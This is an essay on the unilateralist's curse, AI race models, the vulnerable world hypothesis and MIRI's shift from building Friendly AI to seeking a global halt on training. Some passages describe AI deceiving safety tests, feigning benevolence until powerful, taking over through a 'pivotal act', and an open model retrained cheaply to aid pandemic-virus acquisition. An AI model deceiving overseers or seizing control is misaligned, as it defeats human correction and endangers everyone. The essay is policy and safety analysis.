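Many overoptimistic decisions do no harm because somebody else catches them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gave the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, since later trials are meant to find such dangers. Armstrong thought the unilateralist's curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI would combine all three.

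People also have little data on rare disasters, so their estimates differ more. If the standard deviation in the example is 2 instead of 1, a single actor decides wrongly 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 per cent of the time. Since the European and Californian laws don't require a licence to train a model, developers still decide for themselves whether to begin.

### Talking first

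The simplest remedy is for the actors to compare their evidence before anyone acts. If five actors use the average of their independent judgements, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45. They then approve the harmful step only 1.3 per cent of the time. A majority vote does nearly as well, at 3.1 per cent, and the voters don't have to explain their reasons.

However, people who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5. At least one of five actors then goes ahead 41 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if their errors are independent. For ten actors, the figures are 54 and 82 per cent. If all the actors made exactly the same error, the figure would be 16 per cent however many there were.

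Correlation between actors' errors makes the unilateralist's curse milder, but it also makes pooling their judgements less useful. With a correlation of 0.5, five actors who average their judgements still go wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a million would go wrong 8 per cent of the time.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, shows how a team can share a mistake. As the physicist Michael Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026), the bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons because they believed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not react. It did react, and the blast was 15 megatons. Because the designers shared this belief, a vote among them would have changed nothing. AI companies hire from a common pool of people, so they probably share some errors about safety too, and an outsider with different training may be more useful for finding those errors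 than another colleague.

Sometimes the actors cannot compare their evidence. They may not know who the others are, or the disputed step may be publishing the evidence itself.

### Demanding stronger evidence

A team that can't consult anybody can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by reasoning like a careful bidder at an auction. The winning bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize, so a careful bidder asks what the prize would be worth if everyone else had bid less. Likewise, one team's decision to launch makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so the team should ask how good the launch would be if everyone else had judged it bad.

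Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, wrote this as

P(V | win) = P(win | V) × P(V) / P(win),

where "win" means being the actor whose decision settles the matter. They then calculated how favourable a judgement should be before an actor goes ahead, assuming that V itself follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor who is alone can accept any judgement above 0. With two actors, each should require at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

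With four actors and a true value of −1, this rule cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The rule rarely blocks a good step. If the true value is +1, at least one actor still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. But if one of the four ignores the rule, the chance of taking the harmful step rises from 9 to 21 per cent.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticises the view that the curse is a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of agent, since rational agents would adjust for it. The correction is fair, but rational actors who cannot talk to each other still do worse than those who can, because each lacks the others' evidence.

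Real people also adjust too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with the results of a 1994 experiment by the economists Holt and Sherman, in which people bid for something the seller might refuse to sell. The average bid was 3.78, while a fully rational bidder would have offered about 3.00. In another version, where the trap was bidding too low, people bid 0.74 when they should have bid about 1.00. In a version with no trap, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00.

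So the bidders went wrong when they needed to work out what they could learn from the other side's response, not simply because they were too eager. A team deciding whether to launch an AI would have far more time to think than a bidder in a laboratory, but it would need to reason in the same way, and its members might not notice that they were in this kind of situation.

### Deferring to the group

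Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity. In a situation like this, an actor who cares about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's expected bias towards acting. Deliberation and stronger evidence are two ways to follow it. An actor can also, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought", deferring to the group without being persuaded.

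Even an absurd rule can help if everybody obeys it. If only the tallest actor may decide, the chance of a mistake in the example falls to 16 per cent, because only one judgement counts. More sensible rules are for actors to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or to act as they think a majority would vote. Biologists agreed on their own procedure in 1974, when many suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed under guidelines from a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

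A vote among the people able to take a step would leave out almost everyone the step affects. It would also favour going ahead, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have gained the means to take it. This is a serious problem with AI, because someone who agreed with Leitl in 2000 had little reason to start an AI company. A vote among the heads of these companies would therefore miss many of the people most likely to vote no.

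The principle also seems to imply that some people whom many now admire acted wrongly. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought that doing so was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also acknowledged that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

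*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* remarks that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting, which is a good reason to watch for abuse of the argument. But the record of mavericks comes from a world that survived all their mistakes, so it is weak evidence about a step that could end the world. Ellsberg's opponents could answer him, and later governments could change the secrecy laws, but nobody could correct the mistake if a team launched an AI that killed everyone.

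The unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo a step. A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the ChatGPT update that flattered users. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall the copies, so it should want much stronger evidence before publishing them.

Giving everyone a veto doesn't solve the problem, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. If five countries must all approve a treaty with a true value of +1, and each judges it with the same errors as before, all five approve only 42 per cent of the time. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), which models agreements between independent parties, points out that every party must sign to form an agreement, but any one of them can usually end it by leaving. A good treaty to restrain AI could therefore fail because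 one government misjudged it, before or after signing.

### Racing without any mistake

Teams can also act too soon even when they judge the danger correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that take too much risk because each wants to finish first. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, Shulman contributed to the work while he was a research fellow at MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, and *Racing* cites Yudkowsky.

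In one model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

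Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own choice. In their first case, nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning.

If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

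s = μ/(en),

and if μ is at least en, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everybody knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and equals Δ/e, again up to 1. A leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

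| Teams | Hostility (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less hostility and a greater weight on skill always reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

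The most surprising result is that risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their position. Such teams have to weigh the average case, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a particular reason to take risks. It can still be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, as the two rows with e = 0.5 show.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's assumptions may not hold. Capabilities may be spread unevenly, and some safety work makes an AI more useful instead of slowing its builders down. A more important limitation is that teams in the model can choose how carefully to race, but not whether to race.

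*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a race to superintelligence and a moratorium. It compares the cost of a catastrophe with the expected payoff from racing, and identifies conditions under which a moratorium serves both countries' own interests. It uses a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, drawn from surveys of researchers. The outcome also depends on how far apart the countries are in the race and how much the winner gains.

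Suppose a government is sure to win the race but faces that 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs C, racing is worse than a joint halt when 0.15C is greater than 0.85W, or C is more than about 5.7 times W. A government that put the risk at 1 per cent would keep racing unless C were more than 99 times W. Two governments with the same interests could therefore disagree about a halt because they judged the risk differently. The more optimistic one would prevent it, so the unilateralist's curse can undo a moratorium even when self-interest can support one.

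### Remedies for error and remedies for rivalry

If all the teams come to trust one another and want the same outcome, the enmity between them (e) falls to zero and no team gains by cutting corners on safety. This does not weaken the unilateralist's curse, which arises even among actors who share a goal.

Sharing information is a more complicated remedy, because evidence about danger helps mistaken teams correct themselves, while news about who is ahead can make a race worse. A developer could tell its rivals how its AI deceived a safety test without revealing how soon it expects to finish the next model. But the two kinds are hard to separate completely, since the way an AI fails a test often reveals what it can do. An outside inspector who sees both could report the dangers and keep the rest confidential.

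A team can reduce the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before it launches, but in a race it may lose to a team with lower standards. Deferring to a vote carries the same risk. A team that loses the vote still has a reason to continue in secret, so the result needs enforcement as well as goodwill. Penalties can deter cheating, but they don't correct a team's sincere belief that a dangerous system is safe. A licence from a competent outside body could address both problems if that body judges the danger better than the teams do.

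Merging teams usually reduces both competition and the chance that one of them goes wrong, because there are fewer independent actors. But it leads back towards the single team that people on the old lists distrusted. In the example, one team still makes the wrong choice 16 per cent of the time. Merging helps more if people who doubted the project keep a real say in it.

In practice the two problems make each other worse, because people who want to win also find it easier to believe that their AI is safe. Suppose wishful thinking raises every judgement in the first example by 0.5. The chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead would then rise from 58 to 84 per cent. Pooling their judgements would still leave a 13 per cent chance of error, since averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

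### What if thousands of people could do it?

These remedies work only if there are few enough actors to talk, vote or sign a treaty. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asked what would happen if there were too many. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back.

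Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have very varied motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

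Nick Bostrom's main example is a history in which anyone who knew how could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the chance of an attack would be only 0.1 per cent if a thousand people knew how. With a million people it would be 63 per cent, and with ten million it would be almost certain. Good intentions are not enough protection either. In an example of the unilateralist's curse, only about one well-meaning actor in 740 would misjudge a step with a true value of −3 as beneficial, but among a thousand independent actors there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one takes it.

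Bostrom also considered other kinds of danger. A few powerful states might each gain by striking first. Millions of people might each do a little harm, as with carbon emissions. A technology might also contain a hidden danger that even careful, cooperative people would miss. He cites the unilateralist's curse to explain why somebody would probably publish a dangerous secret, and *Racing to the Precipice* on the danger that a leading AI developer must either launch too early or give way to someone less careful.

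He thought one actor's caution would do little against most of these dangers. But he also answered developers who say that somebody else will build a technology if they don't. He argued that they would be wasting their time if their work didn't make the technology arrive sooner, and that if it did, even a month could matter, because people could have used that time to prepare a defence.

Bostrom concluded that general protection would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong government between them. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI watched for suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He didn't claim that people should build it, and he warned that it could help despots and that a captured world government, like a bad singleton, might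 be permanent.

The remedy for too many unilateral actors could be a power that nobody can resist, which Leitl called intrinsically evil in 2002. More limited measures, such as controls on the most dangerous equipment, would leave people much freer but would fail against a danger that needs only ordinary materials. Bostrom doubted that governments would have time to build anything stronger once such a danger became obvious.

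Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) described an opposite view, which he called the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that even in today's semi-anarchic world, people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen thought many technology enthusiasts assumed this without arguing for it. No ordinary experiment can settle the question, because it concerns technologies that nobody has invented. Nielsen hoped that people could design surveillance with strong guarantees of liberty, but he had no design for it.

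By 2026 he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at huge expense. In 2026, he argued, bioengineering plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. This question is more useful than a yes-or-no hypothesis because governments can act on particular dangers without first deciding whether the urn contains a black ball.

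Nielsen's main fear about superintelligence is that it will discover cheap "recipes for ruin", simple ways to cause immense destruction. He doubts that training an AI to refuse dangerous requests will prevent this for long. One group of researchers retrained an openly available language model for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen compares making a powerful AI safe to making matches safe. Americans manage the danger of fire mainly through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire codes, and in 2014 they spent more than $300 billion on fire safety.

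The comparison with a match works best for models that anyone can download and alter, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account. But if Nielsen is right that the danger lies in knowledge itself, a team could build an AI that behaves perfectly and still launch it too soon, because the AI's discoveries would spread before other people had built defences against them. Yudkowsky's early plan avoided this problem only by assuming that the first AI would become powerful enough to stop everyone else.

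## Why did defenders of a small-team launch come to ask for a treaty?

In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought the best hope was for one careful team to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. By 2023 he wanted governments to stop every large AI training run in the world, with no end date. The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, changed its position in the same way.

### Three kinds of plan

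Yudkowsky (2008) made his most careful case for a small team in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book about global catastrophes. He sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to finish a task. A majoritarian plan needs most members of a large group, such as voters or countries, to act in a certain way. A unanimous plan needs everyone to cooperate, so one holdout can ruin it.

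He dismissed unanimous plans as impossible. He thought majoritarian plans sometimes worked for people who could give decades to them, but warned that history books mostly cover the movements that succeeded and leave out the far larger number that failed. He considered raising a hundred million dollars hard too, but "vastly easier" than changing world politics.

Which kind of plan AI required depended, he thought, on facts about the technology that nobody could choose.

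| What a hostile AI could do | What Friendly AIs could do | Plan required |
|---|---|---|
| The first one could not cause a catastrophe alone | A majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a hostile minority | Majoritarian: make most AIs Friendly |
| The first one could not cause a catastrophe alone | A single Friendly AI could protect people from many hostile ones | Local and fairly easy: build one Friendly AI |
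| The first to pass some threshold of intelligence could kill everyone | The first to pass it could stop hostile AIs from ever appearing | Local and extremely hard: make the first one Friendly |
| Any one could destroy humanity despite all protection | None could stop people from building more AIs | Unanimous: nobody ever builds a hostile one |

Yudkowsky thought the case in the third row was the most likely, because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence. He also argued that it was safer to prepare for a jump. If none came, the work on Friendliness would still help make most AIs Friendly, whereas a plan designed for slow progress would fail completely if there was a jump. He thought humanity was doomed in the last case, because if new superintelligences kept being created, one would eventually be hostile. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile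 AI among twenty would be 64 per cent.

He applied the same classes to restraint. A local group could speed up a good technology, but slowing down a bad one required a majority, and stopping it usually required everyone. He therefore advised people to ask which technologies they could realistically speed up or slow down, and in what order they wanted them to arrive.

He also refused to wait for people to make themselves more intelligent. He argued that uploading a brain and then improving it would take more computing power, and probably more science, than building an AI. He compared it to enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747, which would be harder than building the 747. He wrote that he might switch jobs if somebody found a safer and easier way to enhance people.

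Two years later, the Institute explained why it was not pursuing the global restrictions that Bill Joy wanted. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI offered such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors. They still favoured research into international cooperation, because they feared an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety might win.

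They also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insights, not just faster computers. The competition already made a treaty look unpromising, and this belief made it look even less so, because inspectors can't track insights the way they can count chips.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who had been the Institute's director of research, attacked its central claim in October 2010. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he said, and had found no clear argument for it. He therefore put one together himself:

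- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
- An AI with roughly human values would probably drift away from them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
- Unless the AI was provably Friendly at the start, a hard takeoff would probably produce one that did not respect people's right to exist.

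Robin Hanson quoted Goertzel's answers in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and the others much less so. He thought human values were robust because they had evolved and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before an AI matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected a fairly gradual path to that point. He doubted that a proof of safety was possible, and proposed building early systems and studying their ethics by experiment.

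The gradual path has turned out much as Goertzel expected, and developers learn a lot by experimenting on their models. But Yudkowsky and colleagues had already pointed out that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Experiments on weaker systems can't rule that out, which is a reason to doubt that testing is enough. It doesn't make disaster "highly likely", though, which was the claim Goertzel objected to.

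On LessWrong, the forum where many of the Institute's supporters wrote, one reader used economics to argue that humanity could survive. Even if an AI did everything better than people, it couldn't do everything at once, so it would still gain by trading with them. Others replied that this argument only compares trading with people to leaving them alone. An AI might also be able to turn its trading partners into something more useful to it, so trade alone wouldn't protect people from an AI that didn't care about them.

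Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, took up the argument with Goertzel in January 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel admitted he felt that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by human standards, which an AI with that goal would not share. His argument was stronger, because a person's intuition can't restrain a machine that lacks it.

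Muehlhauser had begun by listing what he thought the Institute and its best-informed critic agreed on, including that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. So their argument was about how to build AI.

### Why Goertzel rejected a ban, and his AI Nanny

The following month, Goertzel gave his reasons for ruling out a ban in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). He and Pitt imagined a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AI was coming. Before it, they argued, a ban would mean giving up useful products to avoid a danger that sounded like science fiction. Afterwards, some countries would keep developing AI to gain an advantage while diplomats negotiated. They also thought nobody could define the difference between a harmless program and a step towards dangerous AI,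 and that a failed ban would leave the work to rogue nations.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was much like the "Sputnik moment" Goertzel and Pitt had described, and countries did compete harder afterwards. But Goertzel and Pitt expected that monitoring would be "next to impossible", which no longer seems right for the largest projects. The laws in Europe and California avoid having to define which kinds of program they cover by counting the operations used in training, whatever the program is for. Goertzel and Pitt allowed that a treaty might be feasible if technical obstacles slowed progress after the Sputnik moment and gave diplomats time to catch up, but no such slowdown has happened.

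They were equally suspicious of "self-appointed elite groups", even saintly ones. Outsiders might take over such a group by force or subvert its leaders, or a member might defect with its secrets. They preferred open-source development, though they admitted that terrorists could copy it.

Yet in another 2012 article, Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. The Nanny might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to prevent dangerous technologies, and it would help end disease and scarcity. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything a large majority would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent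 AI.

The Nanny would solve the enforcement problem that Leitl could not, but it would be the irresistible enforcer that Leitl called evil. It would also have to follow its instructions for up to two centuries while being smarter than anyone who might correct it. Ensuring that is a large part of the Friendly AI problem, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee a solution. Still, the proposal shows that even an enthusiast who rejected the Scary Idea thought extra time might be very valuable.

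### Karnofsky's 90 per cent

The most damaging criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, a possible source of money as co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People kept asking him to assess the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it and argued that its plans would increase the risk of a catastrophe if people accepted them.

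He asked readers to suppose that the Institute had built its AI, had a formal argument that the AI was Friendly, and had shown it to a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. If the Institute then switched the AI on, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The proof might contain a mistake, or might prove something other than what the programmers meant. The values they meant might themselves be disastrous, or the AI might have a false picture of the world that showed only after it had changed a great deal. The plan would be "the world's largest bet", and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

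Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his figure. But if success requires four independent things to go right, and each has a 56 per cent chance, the plan fails about 90 per cent of the time. Even at 80 per cent each, it fails 59 per cent of the time. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, who pointed out that specialists still publish mistaken proofs of security after decades of practice.

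Karnofsky thought the Institute had neglected a safer alternative to building an agent, a program that carries out its own plans. The alternative was a tool, such as Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He thought a highly intelligent tool could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent.

Yudkowsky replied that a general planning program would not be much like a map, because people can check a driving route at a glance but not a long plan for curing cancer. He argued that the program would also need a model of what people cared about before it could warn them of the side effects that mattered to them. Muehlhauser was more conciliatory, writing that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

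Developers first built chatbots that only answered questions, which were something like Karnofsky's tools. Then they turned the same models into agents, because an agent can finish a job instead of describing how to do it. So a powerful tool is possible, as Karnofsky said, but having one doesn't stop people from building agents.

Karnofsky had considered that objection and argued that anyone who rushed to launch an agent to gain power would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, because using it would slow the project down. He thought the sensible response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is an argument for restraint, and it applies to the Institute's whole plan to publish good ideas and hope that whoever launched an agent first would use them.

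### Pivotal acts

The Institute still meant to build the AI itself. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to make a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". Over the next few years, he and his colleagues narrowed the first AI's task from carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes to performing a pivotal act that would stop anyone else from launching a dangerous AI. People could then take their time over everything else.

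Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was an AI destroying the world's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. He did not recommend this, but used it to show roughly how much power such an act would take. A pivotal act is easier than his earlier plan in one respect, because the builders have to get only one task right, not the whole future. But an AI that can stop every laboratory on Earth can also defeat any government that tries to protect a laboratory. The team would therefore need nearly as much power as under the earlier plan, and would be acting without anyone's permission.

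Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, argued in a 2022 essay that merely intending to shut down other AI developers by force does harm, long before anyone can do it. Developers who learn of such a plan have good reason to distrust the team behind it, hide their own work and try to finish first. Governments have reason to worry too. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this distrust counts as a rise in hostility, which makes a disaster more likely.

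Critch also questioned whether governments' failure to control AI means that one laboratory must do it alone. A team whose AI was powerful enough to disable every rival could instead use it to demonstrate the danger and help governments write and enforce rules. This might end the danger just as well, with many institutions taking part. Critch's objection is very hard to answer if the leading team has a year, but a demonstration may come too late if a rival is a week from launching something lethal.

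### MIRI gives up on its own research

According to *Is Rushing Friendly AI Our Best Hope of Preventing Grey Goo?*, the Institute predicted in 2000 that it would create a Friendly AI in five to twenty years, and probably in eight to ten. In December 2020, at the end of that twenty-year period, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

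MIRI recounted its changes of strategy in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. At first it tried to speed up AI, because Yudkowsky believed that greater intelligence brought greater morality. Around 2003 it began working on how to make AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in clear thinking and existential risk. In 2013 it began to concentrate on the mathematical theory of reasoning machines, and in 2017 it moved to research that involved more engineering. When that failed too, it spent two years looking for another plan. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

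MIRI turned towards governments in 2023 partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some MIRI staff had expected, and in a poll that autumn MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AI reached human level. It also did so because the public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader began by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

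MIRI wrote that efforts toward a treaty "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. If governments would not agree to halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI had come to rank a treaty above the technical plan mostly because it had lost so much confidence in the technical plan.

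Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed. In a note to the announcement, she wrote that MIRI's real advantage was in research. She expected little from regulation in the following one to three years, and thought officials and company leaders needed technical evidence more than philosophical argument.

A commenter objected more broadly that perhaps ten to twenty people had attacked the problem with original ideas, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and then Einstein's theory arrived quite suddenly. On this view, MIRI's failure is good evidence against MIRI's approach but weak evidence that nobody can succeed. That seems right, but it leaves open how long success would take, and a single group that has failed for twenty years is in no position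 to launch an advanced AI.

The new policy depends on that pessimism. When another commenter worried that apparent progress in AI safety would ruin MIRI's credibility, a reply from MIRI's side conceded that without the premise "we won't crack open alignment in time" its writer would be much less keen on government intervention. (Alignment is the now usual term for making an AI's goals match what people want.)

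In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that public communication and policy were its top priority. The next month, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) called extinction "extremely likely" without an international suspension.

### The article in *TIME*

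In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. He said what he thought was necessary in a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023).

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

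Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 took more than sixty years, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He argued that people who got it wrong the first time would be dead and couldn't learn from the mistake. This argument is very close to Karnofsky's 2012 objection.

Readers immediately argued about the airstrikes. One pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and that neither attack had led to war. Another answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if somebody bombed a data centre in China or the United States.

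Another reader thought the plan made sense for someone who put the risk from AI above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20 per cent. This is too simple, because the answer also depends on how well the treaty would work. Suppose enforcement adds a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, an expected loss of 2.5 per cent of all people. If the treaty halves the risk of extinction from AI, it saves more lives than it loses, on average, whenever that risk is above 5 per cent. If it cuts the risk by only a tenth, the risk has to be above 25 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, the treaty would therefore save lives on balance in the first case but not in the second.

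Yudkowsky and Soares developed the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, so nobody can choose precisely what it will want. A superintelligence with strange wants would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live. They suggest that an international authority monitor anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, about half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI lists the book and its governance work among the recent results of donations, which used to pay for alignment research.

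The certainty in the title is the weakest part of the case. A critic of the *TIME* article had already complained that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support "everyone will die" without expressing doubt. The calculation shows that the policy doesn't require such certainty, and claiming it may put off people who estimate the risk at 20 or 30 per cent and would otherwise support a treaty.

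### Force in 2000 and in 2023

Yudkowsky has fairly consistently opposed private violence since 2000, when he condemned Leitl's proposal to bomb laboratories. In early 2023 he wrote that he opposed individuals who initiate violence, but would accept police or even military action against laboratories working on exceptionally deadly germs. He said he would back a treaty against large training runs in the same way. A published treaty also lets everyone know beforehand what will lead to an attack, unlike Leitl's "convincing threat".

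However, he changed his mind about politics. In 2000 he wanted to keep politics out and trust the engineer, but in the *TIME* article he asks politicians to overrule the engineers.

The airstrikes would also fall on countries that had never joined the treaty. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that this was imposing one's will on a country outside the agreement rather than enforcing it. People in such a country could make Leitl's complaint that nobody had asked them. The treaty's members could answer that the data centre threatened their lives without their consent. The strength of that answer depends on whether the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes.

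His 2008 classification of strategies helps explain why force matters so much to the plan. A halt that needs every country's agreement is a unanimous strategy, which he had called impossible. The threat of force makes the plan a majoritarian strategy, in which most of the powerful countries agree on a halt and impose it on the rest. This requires that members be able to find forbidden projects.

If AI had developed as Yudkowsky once expected, a few brilliant programmers with a new theory would have built it, and they would have been almost impossible to find. Companies instead built today's models with enormous numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that draw as much power as a city. Twenty years after he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation, Yudkowsky named several himself, and nearly all of them concerned GPUs. The industry's dependence on chips is the best reason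 he could have for changing his mind about enforcement, because anyone can check it. That dependence may be temporary, since better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips required.

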